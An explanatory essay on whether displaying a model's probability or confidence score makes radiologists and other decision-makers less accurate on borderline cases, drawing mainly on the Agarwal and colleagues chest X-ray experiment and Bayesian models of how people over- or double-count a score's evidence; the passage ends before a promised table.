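# Does showing a model's confidence score make people less accurate on borderline cases?

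## What is a borderline case, and how could a score do harm there?

Machine-learning models estimate probabilities for many decisions that people still make themselves, such as whether a patient has a disease, a borrower will default, or a statement is false. The person often sees the estimate as a number before deciding. This is meant to help people rely on the model where it is reliable and on their own judgement where it is not, but the experimental evidence that it does so is mixed. In at least one large experiment, radiologists who saw the number did worse than those who did not on cases where the model was unsure.

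Suppose a radiologist is reading a chest X-ray and sees a model's estimate of a 40% chance of airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung that may be fluid, pus or blood. She has to decide whether to recommend follow-up. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) put 227 radiologists in roughly this position in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The study's reporting scale labels anything from 30% up to 50% "Unlikely". But an unlikely finding can still deserve follow-up, and whether this one does depends on factors the number doesn't include.

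### What the number means

The 0.40 is a model score, which is the probability the model assigns to a case being positive. Many systems instead display a confidence score, which is the probability the model assigns to its answer being right. For a yes-or-no question, the confidence score is the larger of the model score and one minus the model score. Here the more likely answer is "no opacity", so the confidence score is 0.60. As Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) note in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, the model score is enough to work out both the answer and the confidence in it. The confidence score alone doesn't show which answer the model favors. A radiologist who sees "60%" without the answer and takes it for a model score will wrongly conclude that the model favors "opacity".

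A model's scores are calibrated if, for every value b, a share b of the cases scored b are positive. This is a property of groups. If a calibrated model gives a hundred X-rays a score of 0.40, about forty of them will show the opacity, but calibration doesn't identify which forty. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases that are positive, was 14.7% for the two main findings in the radiology experiment. A model that gave every X-ray there a score of 0.147 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help anyone distinguish positive cases from negative ones. A score of 0.40 is nearly three times the base rate, although the word "Unlikely" may suggest a low risk.

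Scores also become inaccurate when the base rate changes. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a correction that assumes positive cases look the same in the old and new settings, and so do negative cases. The corrected odds (the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence) are the old score's odds multiplied by the new base-rate odds and divided by the old base-rate odds. A score of 0.40 that was right where 14.7% of cases are positive should be about 0.17 in a clinic where 5% are.

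### Where the decision flips

Suppose a correct decision costs nothing, a false alarm (acting on a negative case) costs cFP, and a miss (failing to act on a positive one) costs cFN. If the probability of a positive case is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cFP, because it goes wrong only when the case is negative. Not acting has an expected cost of p × cFN. Acting is cheaper once p passes the value at which the two are equal:

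p* = cFP / (cFP + cFN)

The decision threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from a person's threshold how they weigh the two errors. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers and colleagues doubt that many men would require a 50% risk, since that would make the two errors equally bad, and suggest that plausible thresholds range from 10% to 40%. In breast cytology, *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) considers thresholds as low as 0.05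 for sending a sample to an expert, the lowest of which treats a missed malignancy as about 19 times as bad as a needless referral.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Decision threshold | Model's confidence score at the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 times | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 4 times | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 times | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| the same | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last column tends to surprise people because, with a threshold of 0.05, the model is 95% confident that a case exactly on the line is negative. A decision can also be easy when the model is as unsure as it can be. At a score of 0.5 with a four-to-one cost ratio, acting has an expected cost of 0.5 and not acting has an expected cost of 2. The cases the model is least sure about are the closest decisions only when the two errors cost the same.

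Thresholds also differ between people. Agarwal and colleagues asked each radiologist for a probability and a recommendation, and inferred from these how each one weighed false alarms against misses. The median radiologist treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold near 0.33. A quarter of the estimated thresholds were below about 0.21, and another quarter were above about 0.56. So a radiologist who sees a 40% probability should recommend follow-up if her values are typical, but not if she is among those most averse to false alarms.

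They can also differ between cases. In Elkan's credit-card example, refusing a purchase gains the bank $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 in goodwill if it is legitimate. Approving it loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 purchase when the chance of fraud is above 40%, and a $1,000 purchase when it is above 4%.

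### When the score is not all there is to know

Exactly at the threshold, the two actions have the same expected loss. If missing a case is four times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, then at a score of 0.20 the expected loss is 0.8 × 1 for following up and 0.2 × 4 for sending the patient home. Both equal 0.8, so choosing at random would do as well as an expert. On this reasoning, mistakes matter least in borderline cases, and any harm from a score there would hardly be worth studying.

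That holds only if nobody has any information beyond the score. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez likewise say that a simple cut-off on a calibrated score is the best rule for someone who decides by the score alone, but that people are usually kept involved because they may have information the model lacks. The model in the radiology experiment used only the X-ray image. A radiologist with the clinical history may also learn whether the patient has a persistent cough, which bears on whether an opacity is pus from pneumonia or blood from a cancer.

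Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the patients with a score of 0.20 have a cough, and that 35% of the coughing patients have the disease, compared with 5% of the others. The average is 20%, so the score is calibrated. A radiologist who follows up the coughing patients and sends the rest home has an expected loss of 0.65 per patient in the first group and 0.20 in the second. Her average is 0.425, just over half of the 0.8 that anyone would incur by using the score alone.

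This fits a result from medical decision theory. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) showed that a doctor should order a further test only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without testing above the upper one. Extra information is worth getting between the thresholds because it can change the decision there. The radiologist's knowledge of the cough works like a test already done, and it is most useful in the cases where the score doesn't settle the decision.

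Anything that weakens her own judgement therefore also does the most harm there. If seeing "20%" led her to handle coughing and non-coughing patients the same way, the loss would rise from 0.425 back to 0.8, even though the number was perfectly calibrated. Automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, is one way this could happen, but not the only one.

The example also shows why no single score is borderline for everybody. With errors still weighted four to one, and if the cough carries the same weight at every score, the right cut-off on the model score is about 0.10 for a patient with a cough and about 0.54 for a patient without one. A score of 0.40 is therefore well above the cut-off for the first patient and well below it for the second. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) proved a general version in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance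 under Human-Alignment*. If the chance of a positive case never falls when the model score and the person's own confidence both rise, the best policy is to use a separate cut-off on the model score for each level of the person's confidence.

### Three kinds of borderline case

A case may be borderline because the model's score is near the decision threshold, because the person is undecided before seeing any score, or because experts disagree about the truth even with all the available information. Many studies use nearness to 0.5 rather than to the threshold, which selects different cases unless both kinds of error are equally harmful.

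These groups overlap, but far from completely. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people guess from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The cases on which the model had low confidence were also harder for people working alone. But an image may be ambiguous to a model that never sees the patient's history and obvious to a doctor who has read it. The difference matters because Agarwal and colleagues found that the model's probabilities hurt when the model was unsure and helped when the radiologist was unsure.

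When experts disagree, the correct answer is itself in doubt. Few chest findings have a definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five specialists for probabilities and counted a finding as present if the average was above 0.5. In about 30% of cases, that average was statistically indistinguishable from 0.5, though some of these cases may be clearer than the test could show with only five readings each. Wrong labels tend to hide effects. If a share e of the labels is wrong, and equally often for people with and without the score, the measured gap between the two groups is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. With three labels in ten wrong, a true loss of ten percentage points would look like a loss of four.

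### What would count as harm

A score does harm if people are less accurate with it than without it on the same kind of case. Low accuracy on borderline cases is not evidence of harm. When a calibrated score is 0.5, a person with nothing else to go on will be right half the time, whichever answer she gives. At 0.6, nobody who relies on the score alone can be right more than 60% of the time. Accuracy also depends on which cases are chosen. Zhang and colleagues' model was right on 84% of held-out cases. For their experiment, they drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, and the model was right on 75% of those.

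Accuracy is an imperfect measure because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In the cough example, sending every patient home would be right 80% of the time, while the radiologist who uses the cough is right only 65% of the time but does far less harm. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, a score could lower accuracy and still improve decisions, or raise accuracy and make decisions worse.

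Whether a score does harm also depends on what people would see instead. Suppose that on cases with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, people are right 70% of the time with no model, 64% with a bare recommendation ("no opacity") and 67% with the score. The score then lowers accuracy by 3 points compared with no model but raises it by 3 points compared with the recommendation, so two studies that use different comparisons could correctly report opposite findings.

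To test what a confidence score adds, Zhang and colleagues showed some of their 72 participants only the model's recommendation and others the score as well. Those who saw the score switched to the model's answer more often when the score was above 80%, but their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the others. Each of the eight versions of the task had only nine people, so the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

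Coarsening a score means replacing the number with a few categories, such as above or below a cut-off. This can remove information the person needs. The label "Unlikely" covers 0.3 to 0.5, so a radiologist with the median threshold of 0.33 could not tell from the label alone whether a patient falls above or below her threshold. But she may be less likely to treat a rough estimate as precise if she sees a category instead of a number.

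The comparison with no model measures the effect of the whole tool and matters most to a hospital deciding whether to turn on the display, but it is hard to run well. If the same radiologist reads a case first without the score and then with it, the effect of the score is mixed with the effect of a second look. If different radiologists read with and without it, differences in skill can hide the score's effect unless the groups are large. Agarwal and colleagues combined several designs to address these problems.

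## What happened when radiologists were shown a model's probabilities?

Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists read old chest X-rays from 324 patients in Stanford University's healthcare system, with and without a model's scores. They then compared the radiologists' answers with the judgement of specialists. The model, CheXpert, gives a separate probability for each of a list of findings. Stanford researchers published it in 2019 after training it on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The main analysis covers two findings that the team had named in advance, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something looks wrong with the heart or the space around it).

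Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the model's scores, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and the X-ray with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results. For each finding, the radiologist set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether to treat or follow up. Before starting, the radiologists saw 50 example X-rays with the model's output, read about its accuracy and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. They knew the model used only the image.

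The cases reached them in three different arrangements:

| Design | Radiologists | How they read the cases | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients, 15 under each condition, none seen twice | Each radiologist reads different patients with and without the score |
| 2 | 33 | 60 patients, each read under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember a case |
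| 3 | 35 | 50 patients, all read without the score and then again with it | The second look could itself change the answer |

The radiologists in designs 1 and 3 worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for US hospitals. Those in design 2 were staff at a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60% of all participants had used AI tools in radiology before. They seem to have been typical readers, since they disagreed with the specialists about 19% of the time, as did the radiologists who originally read the same X-rays at Stanford.

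### No gain on average

Agarwal and colleagues compared the model with the radiologists using a measure called the AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect reader gets 1. CheXpert's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the radiologists' reports with the model's scores reached 0.88, so using both could improve the results.

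The radiologists took the scores into account. When they saw them, the average gap between their probabilities and the model's shrank by 18.3%. But they didn't become more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the distance between the reported probability and the specialists' verdict, which counts as 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. The average error was 0.226 with the X-ray alone and 0.003 higher with the scores added, with a standard error of 0.004 on the difference. That difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the estimate is precise enough to make it unlikely that the scores reduced error by more than about 2%. Readings also took about 4% longer with the scores.

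Giving radiologists the clinical history reduced their error by 4%. This is some evidence that radiologists can use information the model lacks. However, the specialists who set the standard had also read the history, so reading it would tend to bring participants' answers closer to theirs.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same data with a different measure and got a slightly more favorable average. Martin counted any probability a radiologist reported above 50% as a "yes" and looked at all 15 findings for which the model gave scores. Accuracy was 90.09% without the scores and 90.61% with them. I wouldn't read much into a difference of half a percentage point, because most of these findings are rare.

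For 13 of the 15 combined, only 4.3% of cases were positive, so someone who always answered "absent" would have been right about 96% of the time.

### When the model is unsure

Seeing the model's score made little difference to radiologists' accuracy on average, but it helped in some cases and hurt in others. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the cases into five bands by score. Seeing the score reduced the radiologists' error when it was below 0.2, but increased both their error and their share of wrong follow-up decisions when it was between roughly 0.2 and 0.6. Error fell for scores between 0.6 and 0.8, but not by a statistically significant amount, and too few patients scored above 0.8 to draw a conclusion.

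This is harm in the strict sense. The model gives an X-ray the same score whether or not the radiologist is shown the score, so each band compares the same kind of case with and without the display. The harmful range also includes 0.33, the median radiologist's decision threshold, so these cases are borderline by either definition that uses the model's score.

Radiologists who saw a score between 0.2 and 0.6 reported higher probabilities, on average, than those who read such cases without seeing the score. Most findings in this experiment were absent, so raising an estimate usually moved it away from the correct answer. The model's scores may also have been too high. In the first design they averaged about 0.31, while the specialists judged only about 15% of cases positive.

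Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of the 192 radiologists in designs 1 and 2 across all 15 findings. They sorted the cases by how far the model's score was from the specialists' average probability. The table shows how much the radiologists' error fell when they saw the score, in points on a 0–100 scale. Negative numbers mean that error rose.

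| Size of the model's error | All cases | Model too low | Model too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 20 points | +0.7 | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| 20 to 40 | −1.5 | +2.7 | −2.9 |
| 40 to 60 | −3.6 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 60 to 80 | −6.6 | −3.6 | −7.0 |
| Over 80 | −16.8 | no cases | −16.8 |

Most of the harm occurred with scores that were too high, while readings were better with scores that were too low by up to 60 points. This fits the harm in the middle of the range. Most patients with a score around 0.40 had no opacity, and if the specialists are sure of that, a score of 0.40 is 40 points too high. But Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from these figures, because the model's error is confounded with how hard the case is and what the radiologist already thought. Hospitals also can't use the table to decide when to hide the score, since nobody knows the model's error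 at the time of reading.

### When the radiologist is unsure

In designs 2 and 3, the same radiologist judged the same case with and without the score, so Agarwal and colleagues could also sort cases by the probability the radiologist gave without it. The score helped radiologists who had been undecided on their own and harmed those who had been confident that the finding was absent. The score therefore did harm on borderline cases if "borderline" means that the model was unsure, but not if it means that the radiologist was.

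The two answers are compatible. Suppose a radiologist would put the chance of an opacity at 5% on her own, and a model's score of 0.40 moves her to 15%. If the patient is healthy, her error has grown by 10 points, which counts both as harm from an unsure model and as harm to a confident radiologist. Now suppose she would have said 40%, and a score of 0.03 moves her to 25%. If that patient is also healthy, her error has shrunk by 15 points, which counts both as help from a confident model and as help to an unsure radiologist. Sorting cases by the model's confidence alone or the radiologist's alone doesn't show what happens when both are unsure, which is arguably the most borderline case.

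The second result is also less secure than the first, because of a statistical effect called reversion to the mean. A radiologist might read one healthy patient's X-ray inconsistently, reporting a 5% chance of disease half the time and 35% the other half. Her average is 20%, so after a first reading of 5% her next will be 15 points worse on average, and after a first reading of 35% it will be 15 points better. If cases were sorted by her first reading, her second readings would look less accurate where she had been confident and more accurate where she had been unsure, even if she never saw the model's score.

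Yu and colleagues found this problem in the same data. When they measured radiologists' unaided error and their benefit from the scores on the same patients, each additional point of unaided error seemed to add about 0.36 points of benefit. When they used separate patients for the two measurements, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues correct for noisy reports when they estimate their model of how radiologists update their beliefs, but they sort the cases in this comparison by the raw reports. Some of the apparent help to undecided radiologists, and some of the apparent harm to confident ones, is therefore probably an artefact of noise. Design 2 contains two unaided readings of every case, one with the history and one without, so sorting by one and measuring the effect against the other would show roughly how much of the effect is due to noise.

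The same caution applies to the largest effects in the paper. Agarwal and colleagues used their model of belief updating to predict where the score should help. In the quarter of assessments where it predicted a benefit, error fell by 0.095. Error rose by 0.042 in the 22.5% where it predicted harm, and by 0.032 in the remaining half, where the prediction was ambiguous. These changes nearly cancel out, leaving the average essentially unchanged. But the sorting depends partly on the radiologists' unaided reports, so noise in those reports could exaggerate the differences.

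### Were the specialists right?

The study used the opinions of five specialists as the truth, so the harm might come from cases where their average was close to 50%. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis on the roughly 70% of cases where the average was clearly different from 50%, and the harm remained when the model's probabilities were in the middle of their range. They also tried several other ways of defining the truth and report the same general pattern.

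The averages varied more. The last column below shows how the scores changed radiologists' error when they didn't have the patient's clinical history, with standard errors in brackets. Positive numbers mean the scores increased their error.

| How the truth was defined | Share of radiologists the model beat | Change in error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists' average above 0.5 (main analysis) | 78% | +0.003 (0.004) |
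| The same, clear-cut cases only | 61% | +0.007 (0.004) |
| Specialists' average above 0.3 | 78% | −0.001 (0.004) |
| Specialists' average probability, not rounded to yes or no | not given | −0.006 (0.003) |
| Other participants' readings, with clinical history | 43% | +0.008 (0.004) |
| Other participants' readings, X-ray only | 48% | +0.019 (0.004) |

So whether the model beats most radiologists depends on who sets the correct answers. When other participants' readings were used as the correct answers, the model was slightly worse than the typical radiologist, and showing its scores hurt accuracy more. This comparison may favor the radiologists, since people with similar training are likely to make similar mistakes. Still, none of the six rows shows a large average benefit from showing the scores.

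### Does the error measure exaggerate the harm?

A more awkward problem is that the main measure of error can rise when a radiologist's probability estimates become more accurate. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain kind of X-ray have an opacity. A radiologist who reports 10% for all of them is off by 0.10 on the healthy patients and by 0.90 on the sick ones, for an average error of 0.34. If a score leads her to report 30%, which is exactly right, her average error rises to 0.42. For any group with less than a 50% chance of disease, reporting zero gives the lowest average error. This matters most for scores between 0.2 and 0.5, which make up most of the range in which the experiment found harm.

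The check that uses the specialists' average probability as the truth largely avoids this. If the specialists say 30%, a radiologist who moves from 10% to 30% counts as more accurate. On that measure the scores reduced average error by about 3%, a result close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Agarwal and colleagues report that the scores still did harm in the middle of the range. The main measure probably overstates that harm, but the harm seems to be real.

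Measuring the accuracy of follow-up decisions has a related problem, because it counts missed cases and unnecessary follow-ups equally, which the median radiologist did not. Radiologists recommended follow-up in 31% of cases, about twice as many as were positive, and their decisions matched the specialists' verdict 73.2% of the time. Never recommending follow-up would have matched it about 85% of the time. If a score of 0.40 makes radiologists more cautious, some of the additional "wrong" decisions may be ones they would defend. However, when Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should read which cases, they weighted the two errors by the radiologists' own values and still found that most cases needing a radiologist should go to one who doesn't see the score.

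### Repeat readings, incentives and use of the scale

Memory doesn't seem to explain the results. In design 2, radiologists moved towards the model's score when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it in an earlier session. Design 1 had no repeated patients. Agarwal and colleagues also analysed only the first condition each radiologist encountered in designs 1 and 2, which earlier parts of the experiment couldn't have influenced. Average error changed by +0.011 with a standard error of 0.018, which agrees with the main result but is too imprecise to add much. Design 3 can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of looking at the case a second time, as Martin also notes, but it contributed only 35 of the 227 radiologists.

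Offering a bonus for accuracy made almost no difference to how the model's scores affected participants' error. Some participants in designs 1 and 3 could win a $120 gift card, with better chances the closer their probabilities were to the specialists' answers. The bonus made them rely on the model more, and seeing its scores moved their reports about 0.054 closer to it, compared with 0.033 for those without a bonus. No real patient depended on the participants, so they may not have tried as hard as they would at work. The bonus result is stronger evidence against that explanation than against an effect of real responsibility, because a gift card is weaker motivation than a patient's life or a lawsuit.

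Radiologists might also use the slider badly. Someone who says 30% when she means "probably not" will look inaccurate even if she ranks the patients perfectly. To correct for this, Agarwal and colleagues replaced each report with the actual share of positive cases among similar reports, once with a separate correction for each radiologist and finding, and once with a single correction for everybody. The average effect of showing the scores was still about zero, and they still reduced accuracy in the middle of the model's range.

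### How much carries over to current tools?

CheXpert was an academic model from 2019, although Agarwal and colleagues consider it similar to the commercial products that followed. A more accurate model would give fewer patients a score in the middle of the range, so fewer would be exposed to the harm. The effect on patients who still got such a score is less clear. Radiologists might respond to a 0.40 from a new model as they did to one from CheXpert. But if the new model's 0.40 gave radiologists more information they didn't already have, the same response could make them more accurate.

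The two main findings aren't representative of everything on a chest X-ray either. CheXpert beat 89% of participants at detecting atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), but only 42% at detecting edema (fluid in the lungs). Agarwal and colleagues found a similar overall pattern when they included the other findings, but Yu and colleagues found more variation when they looked at findings one at a time. More accurate scores brought more benefit for eight findings, including both main ones, but less benefit for bacterial pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

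As with CheXpert, radiologists reading three-dimensional breast X-rays did not improve significantly on average when they had a model's help. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found this for both junior and senior radiologists. The result doesn't show whether uncertain scores did harm, because harm in some cases could have offset benefits in others, or the tools could have made no difference to anyone.

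The experiment also couldn't show what happens as people get used to a tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced a commercial model that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the model's positive findings at first, but 12% by the second year. Patient mortality didn't change, so it's unclear whether they had learned to trust the model appropriately or had stopped checking it as carefully. Agarwal and colleagues' participants had 50 example images and at most four sessions with CheXpert, so they probably behaved more like the hospital radiologists did in the early months.

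## How can accurate information make a decision worse?

The radiologists who did worse with CheXpert's middling scores still had the same X-ray, plus a score from a model that was more accurate than most of them. They were free to ignore the score, so they probably did worse because they used it badly. Economists have worked out which ways of misusing a score can make decisions worse.

### What ideal use would look like

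Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. Someone who follows it, and who correctly understands what each score means for cases like the one in front of her, can't make worse decisions on average because she saw the score. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains that she can always ignore the score, so her best strategy with it is at least as good as her best strategy without it. The paper splits the effect of assistance into the value the score would have if she used it perfectly and a penalty for using it imperfectly. Assistance makes her decisions worse when the penalty is larger than the value.

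This guarantee is about expected cost rather than accuracy, and a radiologist who most wants to avoid misses may accept more follow-ups that count as errors. So the extra errors at middling scores don't quite prove that the radiologists misused the scores, although Agarwal and colleagues treat them as proof. Their calculation of what ideal users would have reported on the same cases is better evidence. Those reports had lower error than the radiologists' unaided reports across the range of scores, but part of the improvement came from correcting each radiologist's tendency to report too high or too low, rather than from using the score.

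The condition of "correct beliefs" is also hard to meet. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a rational person who doesn't know how closely the model's predictions track the truth. If she knew, any information in the prediction that was new to her would help. Without that knowledge, she can be sure of a gain only under much narrower conditions. The easiest case is when her errors and the model's are negatively correlated, so that the model tends to err high where she errs low. When Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of language models, the errors were positively correlated. A cautious person in that position may do best to ignore the model, in which case it neither helps nor harms her.

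### How much evidence is a score of 40%?

The calculations are easier with odds. A probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among positive cases than among negative ones. For a calibrated score, it equals the score's odds divided by the base-rate odds. If 10% of patients have a condition, the base-rate odds are 1/9. A score of 40% has odds of 2/3, so its likelihood ratio is 6.

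| Score | Multiplies the odds by, if 10% of cases are positive | Multiplies the odds by, if 50% are positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 6 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 9 | 1 |

A score of 40% leaves the answer uncertain, but it can still be strong evidence, which is easy to miss when people call it "unsure". For a condition that only 10% of patients have, a score of 40% multiplies the odds by 6, while a confident score of 3% divides them by about 3.6. A score equal to the base rate provides no evidence. In the radiology experiment, the base rate was 14.7%, so every score in the harmful range of 20% to 60%, taken at face value, was a reason to think the finding more likely than usual.

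To describe how people actually respond to a score, Agarwal and colleagues use an equation that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. It uses the logarithms of the odds, which turn the multiplication into an addition:

log-odds after seeing the score = b × (evidence from the score) + d × (own log-odds)

The evidence from the score is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. In the equation, b is the weight on this evidence and d is the weight on the radiologist's own judgement. If both weights are 1 and the evidence includes only what is new to her, the equation is Bayes' rule. The equation only summarises how her reports change, and Agarwal and colleagues take no position on how she thinks.

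A person who sees a model's confidence score can depart from Bayes' rule by giving the score too little weight, giving it too much, or treating evidence they already had as new.

### Too little weight and too much

Suppose a radiologist follows up patients whose risk is at least 30%, and she puts one patient's risk at 20% before seeing the model's score. The model uses only information she hasn't seen. The table shows her final estimate if she gives her own judgement full weight (d = 1) but gives the score half or double the correct weight.

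| Likelihood ratio of the score | Correct estimate | Half weight (b = 0.5) | Double weight (b = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 22% | 21% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 23% | 36% |
| 2 | 33% | 26% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 33% | 80% |

If she gives the score half weight, she sometimes misses its benefit. At a likelihood ratio of 2, for example, she should follow up but doesn't, though she wouldn't have without the score either. If she gives it double weight, she makes a mistake she wouldn't have made without the score. At a likelihood ratio of 1.5, she follows up a patient she should have sent home. Weaker evidence doesn't take her past the threshold, and with stronger evidence following up is right anyway.

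Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds generally and illustrate it with a diagram. The horizontal axis is the radiologist's own log-odds, and the vertical axis is the new evidence in the score. Without the score, a vertical line at her threshold separates the patients she follows up from those she doesn't. If she uses the score ideally, the boundary slopes, because strong evidence from the score can make up for her own low estimate. The two wedges between these lines contain the cases where the score should change her decision. If she underweights the score, her boundary stays inside the wedges, so she gets some of the benefit and no harm. If she overweights it, her boundary swings past the ideal one, and she gets the cases between the two wrong when she would have been right without the score.

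Underweighting is guaranteed to be harmless only if d is exactly 1. If d is 0.88, as Agarwal and colleagues estimate, seeing even an uninformative score moves her own estimate towards 50%. An estimate of 28% becomes 30.3%, which crosses a 30% threshold. But this affects only initial estimates between about 27.6% and 30%, so it can't explain much of the harm.

### Counting the same evidence twice

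In the table above, the model had information the radiologist lacked, but in the experiment both had the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "signal dependence neglect" for treating a score as independent evidence when it is based partly on things the person has already seen.

Suppose 10% of patients have the condition, and the radiologist has noticed everything in the X-ray that the model detected. The image raises the odds from 1/9 to 2/3, a probability of 40%. She has also read the patient's history, which is reassuring and halves the odds to 1/3. Her own estimate is therefore 25%, below her threshold of 30%, and she is about to send the patient home.

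She now sees the model's score of 40%. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it adds no new information because she has already taken the image into account, so the correct estimate is still 25%. If she treats the score as independent evidence, she counts the image twice. She multiplies her odds by 6 again and gets odds of 2, or 67%.

Real radiologists changed their estimates much less than that. With the estimated weights of b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, 0.26 × 1.79 − 0.88 × 1.10 gives log-odds of about −0.50, or a probability of 38%. That is still above her 30% threshold, so she follows up. This is a mistake by her own standards, because a 30% threshold means that a miss is about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1, the expected harm for a patient with a 25% risk is 0.58 for sending him home and 0.75 for following up.

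Underweighting the score therefore limits the damage from double-counting but doesn't remove it. Even if this radiologist gave her own judgement full weight, she would have to give the score a weight below 0.14 to keep the right decision. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for any positive weights and any threshold, signal dependence neglect makes the decision worse in some cases.

The mistake matters most for people whose own estimate is somewhat below the threshold. With the estimated weights and a redundant score of 40%, everyone whose own estimate is between about 18% and 30% wrongly moves above the threshold. Someone who starts at 5% ends at about 11%, which makes her estimate worse but doesn't change her decision.

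Signal dependence neglect can also move people in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist sees a striking shadow, and the model usually gives images like this a score of 70%. A score of 40% is then mildly reassuring because it is lower than she would expect, so she should lower her estimate. If she compares the 40% with the 10% base rate instead, she raises it. Overweighting alone can't cause this error, because it exaggerates the correct change without reversing it.

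Double-counting also happens at low scores, but does less damage there. If the score is 3%, counting it twice makes the radiologist too confident that the patient is healthy. Most such patients are healthy, so her measured error usually falls. At 40%, she becomes too worried about patients who are also mostly healthy, and her error rises. This would explain why the harm appeared at mid-range scores. It also implies the harm depends on the base rate. On a task where half the cases are positive, a score of 50% provides no evidence either way, so counting it twice has no effect.

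Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when double-counting does harm on average. They define overlap as the share of the model's evidence that the person already has. In their theory, someone who completely ignores the overlap can do worse with the model than without it only if the model is weak compared with the person and the overlap is greater than 1 − b/2, where b is the weight the person gives the model's evidence and their own evidence has a weight of 1. That threshold is 50% for someone who gives the model full weight (b = 1) and 87% for someone who gives it a weight of 0.26. Persuading people to trust a weak, redundant model more can therefore make them less accurate.

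The average losses in this theory are small. By its accuracy formula, a person who is right 76% of the time alone and gives full weight to a model whose evidence she already has would still be right almost 75% of the time in the worst case. The formula assumes that half of all cases are positive and that false positives and false negatives are equally bad, so it doesn't apply directly to chest X-rays. But it suggests how double-counting could greatly reduce accuracy near the threshold while barely changing the overall average.

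### Which mistake did the radiologists make?

Radiologists who couldn't see the model's score still reported higher probabilities when the score was higher, both among patients with the finding and among those without it. So the radiologists and the model were responding to some of the same features, including misleading ones, and a radiologist who saw the score could count that evidence twice.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights from 11,420 pairs of assessments in which the same radiologist judged the same case with and without the score. They compared three versions of the equation. In the first, radiologists treat the score as independent of everything they have seen. In the second, they allow for the overlap between the score and their own view of the same finding. In the third, they also account for the patient's other findings. This third version corresponds to Bayes' rule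 if both weights are 1. A lower J-statistic means a better fit.

| How radiologists treat the score | b | d | J-statistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As independent evidence | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allowing for overlap on the same finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Allowing for overlap on all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The first version fits much better than the others (p < 0.001) and is the only one that reproduces the harm at middling scores. It correctly predicts that radiologists' average estimates rise at those scores, while ideal use and the third version both predict a fall. A radiologist whose only error was underweighting the score would have become more accurate at every score level.

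A second test uses the three groups of cases for which Agarwal and colleagues predicted a benefit, harm or an ambiguous effect. The groups differ in how double-counting would affect the radiologist's estimate. The numbers are changes in average error on a scale from 0 to 1, so negative numbers mean improvement.

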